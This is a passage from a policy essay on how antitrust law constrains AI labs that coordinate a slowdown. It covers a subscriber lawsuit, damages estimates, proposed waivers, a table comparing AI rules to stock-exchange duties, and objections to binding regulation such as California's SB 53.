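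On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, since companies can say similar things without agreeing to anything, and the law generally protects their right to ask the government for regulation. A private deal to slow down would carry much more legal risk.

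A safety motive might not protect such a deal in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. Labs that agreed to stop because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

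A successful private antitrust claim brings triple damages. If 20 million subscribers convinced a court that a joint three-month delay had cost them $15 each, their losses would be $300 million and the labs would owe $900 million. A lab that broke its own safety framework would owe California at most $1 million per violation. On these numbers, labs would owe far more for agreeing to slow down than for breaking a safety promise.

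Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman answered that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work, because labs can share test methods and warn one another about flaws without limiting what they sell. Coordinated limits on training are harder to defend under antitrust law.

*AI & Antitrust*, published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects antitrust experts' views on cooperation between AI labs. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption broad enough to cover a joint pause could also cover a joint delay of cheaper products, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Regulators could instead use guidance to approve a specific plan, such as a shared rule to stop training when outside inspectors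 find a particular danger. That would reassure labs about government lawsuits but would not necessarily prevent private ones.

The exchanges avoided this problem because the SEC can authorise them to act together. Competing exchanges wrote a joint plan for the price bands, and the SEC approved it. No regulator can authorise AI labs to act together.

### How the instruments compare with exchange rules

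| Instrument | Closest exchange counterpart | Main difference | What the lab gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | A market maker's duty to quote | The lab writes the duty and can rewrite it | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code | A written market-making agreement | The lab proposes the terms, and a regulator can reject them | An easier way to show compliance |
| Negligence law | None | It acts only after harm | Nothing |
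| June executive order | A voluntary quoting programme | The government pays nothing for taking part | Perhaps fewer surprises at release |
| Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | A halt in one share | It stopped one firm while its rivals kept selling | Nothing |
| Growth limits in the SAFE AI Act | Price bands | They could bind every US lab, but not foreign ones | Rivals face the same limits |

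The last column matters because the duties that held on exchanges came with pay or privileges, while labs get almost nothing for accepting theirs. Kierans and colleagues suggest a privilege borrowed from nuclear power. A US law of 1957 caps what the industry must pay after a nuclear accident, and they think a similar cap could encourage labs to accept certified safety standards. But victims' losses could far exceed the cap, and they would bear the excess.

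A rule that binds all labs at once needs much less compensation, because each lab roughly keeps its place.

### Objections to binding rules

One objection is that a law may lock in a bad test. Critics of an earlier California bill, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, warned that a fixed computing threshold would go out of date, catching routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient training. SB 53 has the same kind of threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own safeguards and having the state check what they claim.

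The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to leave tests out of a statute, but not to let a lab weaken its own rules overnight. California could make a loosened framework take effect only after, say, 90 days, with exceptions for emergencies. The lab could still correct a bad test, but it could not immediately loosen a rule that had become inconvenient.

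Rules can also favour large firms, which spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. SB 53 limits this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties. Requiring approval before release would be harder on newcomers, and incumbents could help write the standards. OpenAI's support for stricter rules deserves some suspicion for that reason, though a rule can benefit both OpenAI and the public.

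The third worry is that work will move abroad. A lab would gain little by moving its head office, because the EU's rules apply to any company that sells a covered model in the EU. Customers could more easily switch to foreign models whose developers face weaker requirements. That risk is small for a law that mainly requires publication, since publishing a framework doesn't slow a lab's work. It would be much larger for a mandatory pause, and if the pause covered only American labs, their foreign competitors could continue while they stopped.
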